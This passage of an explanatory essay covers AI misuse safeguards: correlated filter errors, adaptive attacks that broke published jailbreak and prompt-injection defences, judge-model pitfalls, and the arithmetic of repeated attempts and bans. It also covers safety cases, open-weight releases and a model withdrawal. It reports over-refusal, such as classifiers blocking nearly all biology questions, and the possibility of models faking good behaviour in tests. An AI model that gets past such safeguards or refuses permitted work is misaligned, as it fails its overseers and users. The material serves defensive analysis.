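Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap more directly by having a probe and two separate classifiers score red-team exchanges. The two separate classifiers ranked the exchanges more similarly to each other than the probe and the stronger classifier did. Combining the probe with the stronger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers, and it used less compute. All three had learned from the same kind of data, so the benefit seems to come from using a different signal. But the comparison included exchanges that all three caught, so a low overall correlation doesn't guarantee that they rarely miss the same attack.

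OpenAI tries to reduce the overlap by training the model's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from the classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". This removes one shared cause of failure, but the layers still process the same text and apply the same company's idea of what is dangerous.

Tests on ordinary questions suggest that building filters from several companies' models would help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often give the same wrong answer. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them. More accurate models also had more highly correlated errors, which would make it harder to build independent filters from the best models available.

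For filters, the better measure is how often they are wrong about the same item, not how often they choose the same wrong answer, because a filter has only two possible answers and two filters that are both wrong always agree. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed on the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. If their errors had been independent, each model would have had to be wrong about 89% of the time to produce that many shared failures, while random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

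*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The best one got 9.5% of the questions wrong, and 1.6% of the questions were missed by all 15, so every other model also made about one in six of the best model's errors. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best model alone, at 90.5%. A filter could do better than a vote by blocking a request whenever any model flags it. But if its models shared errors at this rate, adding the other 14 could cut the best model's misses by a factor of six at most, and the filter would block every harmless request that any of the 15 wrongly flagged.

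Legal questions are a poor stand-in for judgements about weapons, so none of these numbers should go directly into a safety calculation. Like sensor failure rates, they also describe accidental errors, not errors an attacker has searched for.

### Signals that the wording doesn't control

Paint can't change the speed that a radar measures. No signal in a conversation is that independent of the prompt, because the model's answer and its internal activity both depend on what the user typed, but some signals are harder for the user to control than others.

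However innocent a request looks, an answer that helps someone make a weapon has to contain the necessary information. The user can get the model to disguise that information, but this makes its answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that changed the form of the answer. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. This loss of accuracy limits attackers less than the constraints on road-sign attacks do, and the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

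An output classifier that never sees the prompt is the more independent check, since a persuasive story in the prompt can't affect it directly, but it has less information. The exchange classifier gives up some independence for more context, as early sensor fusion does, and this tradeoff worked well in Anthropic's tests. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company could run both, but they chose the simpler system.

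A probe on the model's internal activity may also detect the meaning of a disguised request even when the words look harmless, because the model has to recover that meaning to give a useful answer. Anthropic considers internal activity much harder to manipulate than the final text, but the multi-turn attacks on circuit breakers showed that attackers can still manipulate it.

The most independent signals, such as a user's verified profession, come from outside the conversation, but, like a car's map, they can be missing or out of date.

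### Needless refusals and needless braking

A more sensitive filter usually refuses more harmless requests, just as a car with a more sensitive obstacle detector brakes for more shadows. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the safeguards on two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 33.8% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, while the newer GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 17.1%. But Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for Sol.

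Even when a filter refuses very few exchanges, most of its refusals can be mistakes. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter catches all the dangerous ones. If it refuses 0.05% of all exchanges, it refuses 50 in 100,000, and 49 of those are harmless.

An average also hides which users are affected most. Over-refusal was more noticeable on chemistry questions in Sharma and colleagues' tests, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. Biologists were affected most when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they blocked almost all questions about biology. In effect, Anthropic excluded biology from the model's operational design domain, as a carmaker might exclude driving in snow.

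In August, after rewriting the list and retraining the classifier, Anthropic cut these interventions by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the classifier still has a deliberate safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are very probably harmless. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model was still of little use for professional biology research.

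Anthropic has become more cautious about cybersecurity in some respects. It suspended Fable 5 after launch, then restored access with a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the next version, Fable 5.1, because the model was better at cyberattacks, though it expected fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch.

A needless refusal is normally less dangerous than needless braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. It is also harder to exploit, because a jailbreaker gains nothing by making a chatbot refuse, whereas someone who projects a false pedestrian can stop a stranger's car. The main harm is that users don't get help, which can be serious for a doctor or a parent with an urgent question about poisons.

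Refusal is an unusually good safe state for a chatbot because the system can reach it at any moment, whereas a car needs time and somewhere to stop. However, the system can't take back text that the user has already read, which is why OpenAI's pause is useful. Refusing is riskier when the model is acting as an agent. If a filter stops it halfway through moving a company's database, the result is closer to a car stopping in the fast lane.

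Anthropic's systems can also keep working with reduced abilities, like a car that slows down after losing a sensor. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead, and the system tells the user. Someone whose ordinary medical question is flagged still gets help. The arrangement is safe only as long as the substitute can't provide the dangerous help, and the substitutes are improving. The substitute was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and the newer Opus 5 by August, though Anthropic considered Opus 5 less capable in biology than Fable 5.

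## Testing jailbreak defences against an attacker who adapts

Anthropic's red-teamers could try another approach when its classifiers blocked one. Researchers who publish a new defence usually give it an easier test, using a fixed list of old attacks or a standard attack program not adapted to the defence. Testing whole cars instead of single networks changed the estimated risk from altered road signs a good deal. With language models, changing the attacker has mattered at least as much as changing the system under test.

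### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, choosing the methods they thought most likely to work against each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Two of the 12 defences, circuit breakers and RPO, are designed to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds to the prompt a computed passage that discourages harmful answers. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, an attacking language model that learned from its own attempts beat circuit breakers 100% of the time and RPO 98% of the time.

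Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten defences against prompt injection. For eight of those they used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent reads messages and files in which an attacker has planted instructions. One language model kept rewriting the planted text while another scored the results, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares this search with AgentDojo's own fixed attack. Every row except the last uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

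| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks the text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
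| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor (Google's commercial filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON (reruns the task without the user's request) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign (a retrained Llama model) | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

The last two defences did no better. StruQ, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions, failed in every case. Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. Attackers still got the protected model to do their task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as an undefended model.

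PIGuard resisted best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. PIGuard raised the median number of queries only from 13 to 46 in the scenarios where the search succeeded.

A fixed test can make even an undefended model look secure. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with no defence added, resisted AgentDojo's fixed attack every time, yet the search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. Someone who added a useless filter and ran only the fixed test could have reported a perfect score.

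Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants broke all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try a scenario and the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

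The tests favoured the attackers, whose search had access to each filter's confidence score and was never banned. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and didn't consider how much effort that should take. Most of the filters were also small, so the results don't transfer directly to the much larger classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI run, though combining several of the small filters didn't stop the attacks either.

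The tests left out agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, because planted instructions can't change such a plan and the attack would fail in most scenarios by design. These agents can do fewer kinds of work. A chatbot has no equivalent protection against jailbreaks, because the user's request is itself the attack.

### Harder to define than a misread sign

Simple variants of known attacks had already broken one published image-model defence after another for years when *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) collected recommendations for testing defences. Nasr and colleagues think that testing of language-model defences is now worse than testing of image-model defences was a decade ago. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that carelessness is only part of the reason, because the problem has also become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

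Jailbreaks have no natural size limit, and there is no agreed standard for which responses are wrong. Studies can therefore differ widely in what they count as an attack or a success, which makes their results hard to compare.

Finding the worst case is harder too. Against an image classifier, a program that follows the gradient finds stronger attacks than any person could. Rando and colleagues describe the same kind of search over text as close to random. People often find the strongest attacks on language models, so a developer can't rely on a program to find the worst case. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two laboratories testing the same product a month apart may be testing different systems.

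Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard even to check whether a language model never explains how to build a bomb, because an attacker can break the request into harmless-looking questions. They are answering the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misread images, since the model should withhold that explanation in every context, whereas an image classifier has to give the label "guacamole" to guacamole but not to cats. They also accept that newer models are generally harder to attack on average, but they see little improvement against the worst attack.

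### Replies that comply and replies that help

Early jailbreak studies checked replies for set phrases. Most studies now use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and Rando and colleagues list several problems with this method. Many judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when it contains nothing dangerous. An attacker can fool the judge as well as the model. And if a defence uses a filter that resembles the judge, both miss the same harmful replies, so the defence gets a nearly perfect score.

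Nasr and colleagues had a related problem when testing StruQ. Their attacking model earned high scores by repeating a phrase many times. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so those scores were not evidence about the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

A judge's mistakes matter more as real successes become rarer. Suppose one attack in 1,000 works, and the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful. It will report about 11 successes per 1,000 attacks, ten of them false. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) dealt with this by having three judge models vote on every apparent success, across 7,826 harmful requests. Most of the attacks the vote confirmed were adaptive, and fixed disguises hardly ever worked. Voting helps less if the three judges make the same mistakes.

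A better measure is how much the reply would help someone. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests, OpenAI scores replies by whether they could meaningfully assist with the harmful request. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, counts a jailbreak as strong only if it extracts forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards would give it. A jailbreak that gets the model to answer but makes it worse at chemistry, for example, would not qualify.

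The Institute warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because even an accurate reply may be of no use to a novice. People without training can't reliably judge the risk, since they don't know whether a weapon design would work.

Companies and hackers disagree publicly about these cases. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic disputed that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic later published a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity, which should at least make such arguments more precise.

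### The arithmetic of repeated tries

However strictly researchers grade a reply, a success rate per attempt means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With one success per 1,000 attempts, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding.

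Providers can close accounts, which changes the result considerably. Let $b$ be the chance that an attempt gets the account banned. The chance that an account produces a success before it is closed, counting a success on the final attempt, is

$$q=\frac{p}{p+b-pb}$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and $b$ at 5%, $q$ is about 2%. An account lasts about 20 attempts, so most attackers with one account lose it before they succeed. But an attacker with $k$ fresh accounts succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^k$, or 86% for 100 accounts. The attack is still possible with bans, but it takes several dozen accounts rather than 1,000 messages from a single account.

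The attacker's chance of success depends mainly on the ratio of $p$ to $b$. If the provider caught half of all attempts instead of one in 20, the attacker's chance with 100 accounts would fall from 86% to 18%. Making the jailbreak itself ten times rarer would have the same effect. A provider that can't improve its filters may gain as much by catching more failed attempts, provided it doesn't ban many honest users by mistake. At a 5% ban rate, a chemistry student whose ordinary questions looked like attempts would lose their account within days.

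The calculation also assumes that the provider can't link the attacker's accounts. If it can link them through a payment card or phone number, it may ban all 100 after catching one. The attacker can also avoid bans by testing attacks on an unmonitored model first, as road-sign attackers do with public detectors, and using the real account only for attacks that already work.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose 99% of forbidden requests never succeed and the remaining 1% succeed one time in ten. The average is still one success per 1,000 attempts, but an attacker who wants one particular request answered now has only about a 1% chance after 1,000 tries, instead of the 63% that independence implies. Learning from refusals raises the attacker's chance, because $p$ rises with practice.

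The attacker must also be able to tell when an attack has worked, and one success must be enough for their purpose. OpenAI expects that someone building a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make that help difficult to get.

### What published curves look like

OpenAI has published attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. It tested GPT-6 Astra on a collection of 1,810 prompt-injection attacks from the security company Gray Swan and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time. The estimate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%.

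If every scenario were equally hard and attempts were independent, those results would imply a success rate per attempt of about 0.6% against Astra and 2.1% against Sol. After 100 attempts, the attacker would succeed in 45% of scenarios against Astra and 88% against Sol. Real scenarios differ in difficulty, so success should rise more slowly with further attempts, which makes 45% and 88% upper limits for an attacker who keeps drawing on the same collection of attacks. An attacker who invented new ones could do better.

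In the results of Nasr and colleagues, the success rate levels off as the number of queries grows. Against GPT-5 Mini protected by MELON, their search succeeded in 71% of scenarios within 800 queries. If every query had the same chance of success, the median successful search would have taken about 280 queries, but the actual median was 110. The search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, so it succeeded early in some scenarios and failed in others. Continuing the same searches would have achieved little, though Nasr and colleagues expect that running several separate searches per scenario would have raised the success rate.

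The contest shows that attackers can break a defence even when very few of their attempts succeed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON, only 0.4% of submissions worked when the model reasoned before acting, compared with 11.1% without MELON, but participants still broke the challenge.

Results from the fixed tests that companies publish need to be interpreted with similar care. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, while Sol refuses 59%. In Astra's system card, OpenAI explains that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from programs instructed to beat earlier models, so it expected those models to score badly. If it built the cyber set the same way, part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. OpenAI's multi-turn test is more demanding because the attackers adjust to the model's answers, and a model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts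 only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra also improved on earlier models in this test, even though OpenAI had not trained it against those attackers.

### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, and it has found one in every system it has tested. Between two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The UK government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

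That comparison rests on two systems, and the two times measure different work. In the first case the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, whereas in the second the expert had to invent a new attack. If somebody published that attack and the company didn't fix the weakness, the next person might again need only minutes. The increase is still progress and, at least for biology, is evidence against the view that defences have barely improved against the strongest attackers.

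Subjects other than biological misuse have much weaker protection. Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models weren't noticeably safer, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The Institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort each company puts into its defences.

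The number of hours an expert needs to break a defence depends on the access they have. For one set of tests, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without some guardrails, and the private reasoning of its safety monitors, and it switched off some of its enforcement. An outsider would have none of this and would need longer. But software may soon do the expert's work. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does take over, hours of human effort will reflect less and less of the resources an attack requires.

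Money may be a better unit for measuring a defence's strength. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test.

When a model withstands one test, the result shows only that breaking it takes more effort than the test involved. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that FAR.AI had failed to break. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI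 supplied, including in longer agentic tasks. AI Frontiers adds that narrower jailbreaks can also be dangerous. A measure based on universal jailbreaks would miss a method that unlocks a single serious kind of attack.

### Which way realism moves the estimate

Wang and colleagues tried published sign-hiding patterns on production cars and found that they worked far less often than the original papers had suggested. When Nasr and colleagues retested language-model defences, the estimated success rate of attacks rose instead, from near zero to above 90% in most cases.

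Wang and colleagues tested real cars, but they didn't redesign their attack patterns after seeing how a car responded. A patient attacker who owned one of those cars might do better. Nasr and colleagues used a realistic attacker who adapted to each defence, but they mostly tested one defence at a time.

Testing a more complete system also lowers the estimated success rate of attacks on language models. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, stopped most of the attacks that got past the model's safety training. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers it uses in production, so the results probably overstate what an ordinary user could achieve. Account bans further reduce the success rate for attackers who don't have a supply of accounts.

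Companies with strong biology safeguards now largely test the whole system against attackers who adapt to its defences. Most researchers proposing new defences don't, so the near-zero attack success rates they report are likely to be far too low. Even the complete systems have so far only made jailbreaks harder for a skilled and persistent attacker.

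## Safety cases, restricted access and withdrawal of language models

A safeguard that only slows jailbreakers down may still be good enough, but before releasing a model, a company needs some way to decide how much delay is enough. AI companies and governments have begun to build rough equivalents of vehicle approval, limits on where an automated car may drive, and recalls. Most of these equivalents work only while the developer keeps the model on its own computers.

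### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the simpler kind, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help with serious harm. If tests show that the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through an argument about safeguards for an imaginary AI assistant. The main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a threshold, which the developer might set in expected deaths per year. Three other claims support it:

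1. The assistant can push the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. A novice has little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. The evidence is experts' assessment of capability tests.
2. While the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, this help doesn't push the risk above the threshold.
3. The safeguards will stay in place for as long as people can use the assistant.

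To support its claim about safeguards, the developer first measures how much work it takes to get around them. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm, and a red team tries to get them answered. The red-teamers can reword or split up the requests, tackle them in any order and use jailbreaks they find online or buy on the black market. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards. This gives a curve for each red-teamer of requests answered against time spent. The developer hires red-teamers for their skill at jailbreaking, pays them bonuses for success and excludes anyone with shares in the company, since shareholders would gain from a release.

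The developer measures account bans separately, because real bans would keep interrupting the test. When a red-teamer does something that would trigger a ban, the system adds time to that person's total instead. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust this estimate for illegal methods the team can't try.

A mathematical model then turns these times into risk. Let $p(t)$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the novice spends time $t$ on it, and let $f_T(t)$ describe how long novices are willing to keep trying. With $a$ attempts a year and an average damage of $D$ per success, the yearly risk is

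$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates $R$ for a world without the assistant and for a world with it, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds. Safeguards enter through $p(t)$:

$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}\Big(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\Big)=p_{\text{unrestricted}}\Big(\frac{r}{Q}\Big)$$

Here $r$ is the number of requests answered, $Q$ is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and $E(r)$ is the total time spent evading safeguards, read from the red team's curves. In this model, $r$ answers are just as useful with safeguards as without, but they take longer to get.

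Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day. An unrestricted assistant would provide them in 20 days. If each answer also takes a day of jailbreaking, the attempt takes 80 days. Suppose also that half of the novices still trying give up every 20 days. Half would then last 20 days but only one in 16 would last 80, so the safeguards would cut the risk by a factor of eight. If a novice could instead spend ten days finding a universal jailbreak that then worked every time, the safeguards would cut the risk by less than a third.

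### The weakest inputs

The red team's curves are the best-supported part of the calculation. Estimates of attackers' patience are much weaker because they come from surveys of experts. If half of the novices in the example gave up every 60 days instead of every 20, the same safeguards would only halve the risk. The number of attempts per year is just as uncertain, much as nobody can predict how often someone will put stickers on a road sign. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Using cautious estimates throughout would make it safer to rely on, but they warn that too much caution could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

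The model also treats attempts as independent. One jailbreak posted online could help every attacker at once, a common-cause failure like an object that defeats both camera and lidar. Clymer and colleagues address this by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold. The developer has promised to respond within one month, so it has time to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

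Those three months depend on the example's settings, on the assumption that news of the jailbreak attracts no new attackers, and on the harm taking weeks of help to prepare. If an attacker needs only a few answers, a month is far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave this case open, and it may well include some cyberattacks, since an attacker can use a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) the day the model writes it.

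The safety case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Clymer and colleagues supported this assumption in 2025 by arguing that language models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A developer would have to check that claim again for every new model.

Some companies already argue in this form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a chapter built around eight claims, but those claims are about harm caused by a model with its own aims, not harm caused by its users.

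### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Unlike a vehicle type, a general-purpose language model does not need approval from a European authority before release. The AI Act instead places duties on the developer, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. According to the European Commission, the part on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this part the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects these companies to test and secure their models.

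artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* summarises the requirements. Companies that sign must analyse risks with methods that include adversarial testing, and must keep gathering evidence after release. Before going further with development or release, they must judge whether the risk is acceptable, using defined risk tiers with safety margins built in. If it isn't, they must act immediately. The safeguards include filters, refusal training, continuous monitoring and access that widens in phases.

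The Code therefore resembles the UN's vehicle rules, which also rely more on the manufacturer's own risk management than on a fixed test. A company could use a calculation like Clymer's to decide whether its risk is acceptable. But two companies with similar safeguards could reach different answers only because their experts disagreed about how patient attackers are.

### One model for two groups of users

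Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

Restricting access to Mythos partly resembles setting a car's operational design domain, because Anthropic allows a capability only under conditions it considers safe. A car can check most of its conditions, such as rain, darkness and the type of road, as it drives. Access to Mythos depends on who the users are and what they intend. Anthropic can check an organisation when it applies, but it can't easily tell whether an employee later misuses the account or a thief takes it over. Like a special driving licence, approval is evidence about the user, but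 it doesn't make the model less dangerous if someone misuses it.

Vetting reduces the conflict between missed attacks and needless refusals. Fable's filters can block more borderline biology questions if professional biologists can use Mythos, though a student or an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify for Mythos. The two versions also need different safety cases. Fable's can rest on how long jailbreaking takes, but Mythos's has to rest largely on vetting, because Clymer's analysis of novices doesn't cover an expert who turns against an approved employer.

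### Removing the hazard from the training data

Safety engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to guarding it, because a guard can fail. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. During development, Moonshot found that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

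It then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had to write an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose. Within three attempts, a version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81.0% for the release version.

That is a small reduction. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%, so removing the data reversed only about a sixth of the increase. An attacker often needs just one working exploit. At 81% per flaw, an attacker with two suitable flaws would have a 96% chance of exploiting at least one, if the results were independent.

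The hazard is hard to remove because it overlaps with useful knowledge. Someone who understands how a program works can often see how to break it, and a model that learns to program well from ordinary code will pick up much of the same understanding. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues describe the effectiveness of removing training data as an open question. They also mention unlearning, in which developers try to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. Unlearning costs less than retraining on cleaned data, but researchers have found ways around the current methods.

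### Once the weights are public

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the full weights by 4 November 2026, and the company published them that day. Moonshot can filter and monitor use of the model on its own website, but once someone runs a downloaded copy on a private computer, it can't do either, ban that person, or fix or recall the copy. Users can retrain the model to stop refusing, or train it on the kind of material that Moonshot removed from the training data. Training on that material takes data, skill and computing power, so removing it still delays users somewhat after the weights are public.

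The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the earlier open-weight model, and the US standards agency NIST published the results in July 2026. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack simulated systems, but it was worse at this than leading American models. In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Its limited skill therefore reduced the risk more than its safeguards did, and K3.1 Pro is much more skilled.

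Clymer's safety case doesn't cover open-weight models. It depends on the assumption that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards, and anyone with the weights may be able to. A developer could argue that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, but that is hard to maintain at 81%. Clymer and colleagues also mention that open models might help society defend itself well enough to offset the added danger.

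Moonshot makes a version of this argument, saying that open access helps defenders such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. It adds that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so the release doesn't extend the most advanced hacking ability available. Maier takes the argument seriously but points out that it rests on Moonshot's own benchmark, which outsiders can't check. The comparison also leaves out the filters around closed models. These limit how much of a closed model's hacking ability an attacker can use, whereas all of K3.1 Pro's is available.

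The EU's Code requires companies to protect a model against unauthorised access only until they release it publicly or retire it. If a thief copied the weights of a closed model, its developer would have the same problem as Moonshot without having chosen to release them.

### Finding and fixing jailbreaks after release

A developer that still controls its model can keep repairing it. In Clymer's safety case, the company pays people who report jailbreaks. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours it retrains the model and its classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found. If a novice can use only three answers a day, a jailbreak that lasts one day helps them very little.

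Anthropic took longer to respond to a jailbreak in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government learned of it by 12 June. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic spent some of that time reviewing the evidence with the government, so the retraining may have been much quicker. The whole response took 18 days, which would meet Clymer's one-month limit but not the 24-hour schedule.

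Faster retraining makes testing harder, as it does for a car's detector. A company that retrained every night would always be running a system its red team had hardly tested. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue as long as the model is in use.

Not every jailbreak needs an urgent response. Anthropic now takes reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service that connects companies with outside security researchers, and is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a severity scale with four criteria:

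- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can already do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain the technique

Judging a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it means a jailbreak's score can fall even when neither the jailbreak nor the model it targets has changed. Every new open-weight model increases what attackers can already do, so the same jailbreak of a closed model would score lower after K3.1 Pro's release than before it.

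Monitoring is meant to catch attacks that no single message reveals. Anthropic reviews past use for patterns of misuse, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that the company keeps all traffic to both models for 30 days. A month of records could expose someone who splits a forbidden project into many innocent-looking questions, but it may not be enough for an attempt that lasts several months unless the company keeps suspicious conversations longer. Honest customers also have their data kept, so a hospital that sends patient notes, for example, has to accept that a copy exists for a month. Forrester warns that safety monitoring now lies close to potential government access.

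Bans work only if the same person can't easily return under another name. Clymer's hypothetical developer checks identities with a service such as the US government's login.gov. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that it had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time. A company with that limitation probably can't be sure that a banned user stays out.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

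The Amazon report also led the US government to intervene. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter that export controls now applied to both models everywhere outside the United States and to all foreign nationals inside it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had prompted the decision. Anthropic's account instead describes a jailbreak of Fable, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos.

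The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to comply and received no detailed concerns beforehand. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Amodei argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow and not a full jailbreak.

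Anthropic later published evidence for this. With the technique, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Less capable models, including an earlier Kimi model, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, even its small Haiku 4.5. If this evidence is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But it showed that the safeguards could fail within days of launch, and officials couldn't know at first whether a more serious jailbreak would follow.

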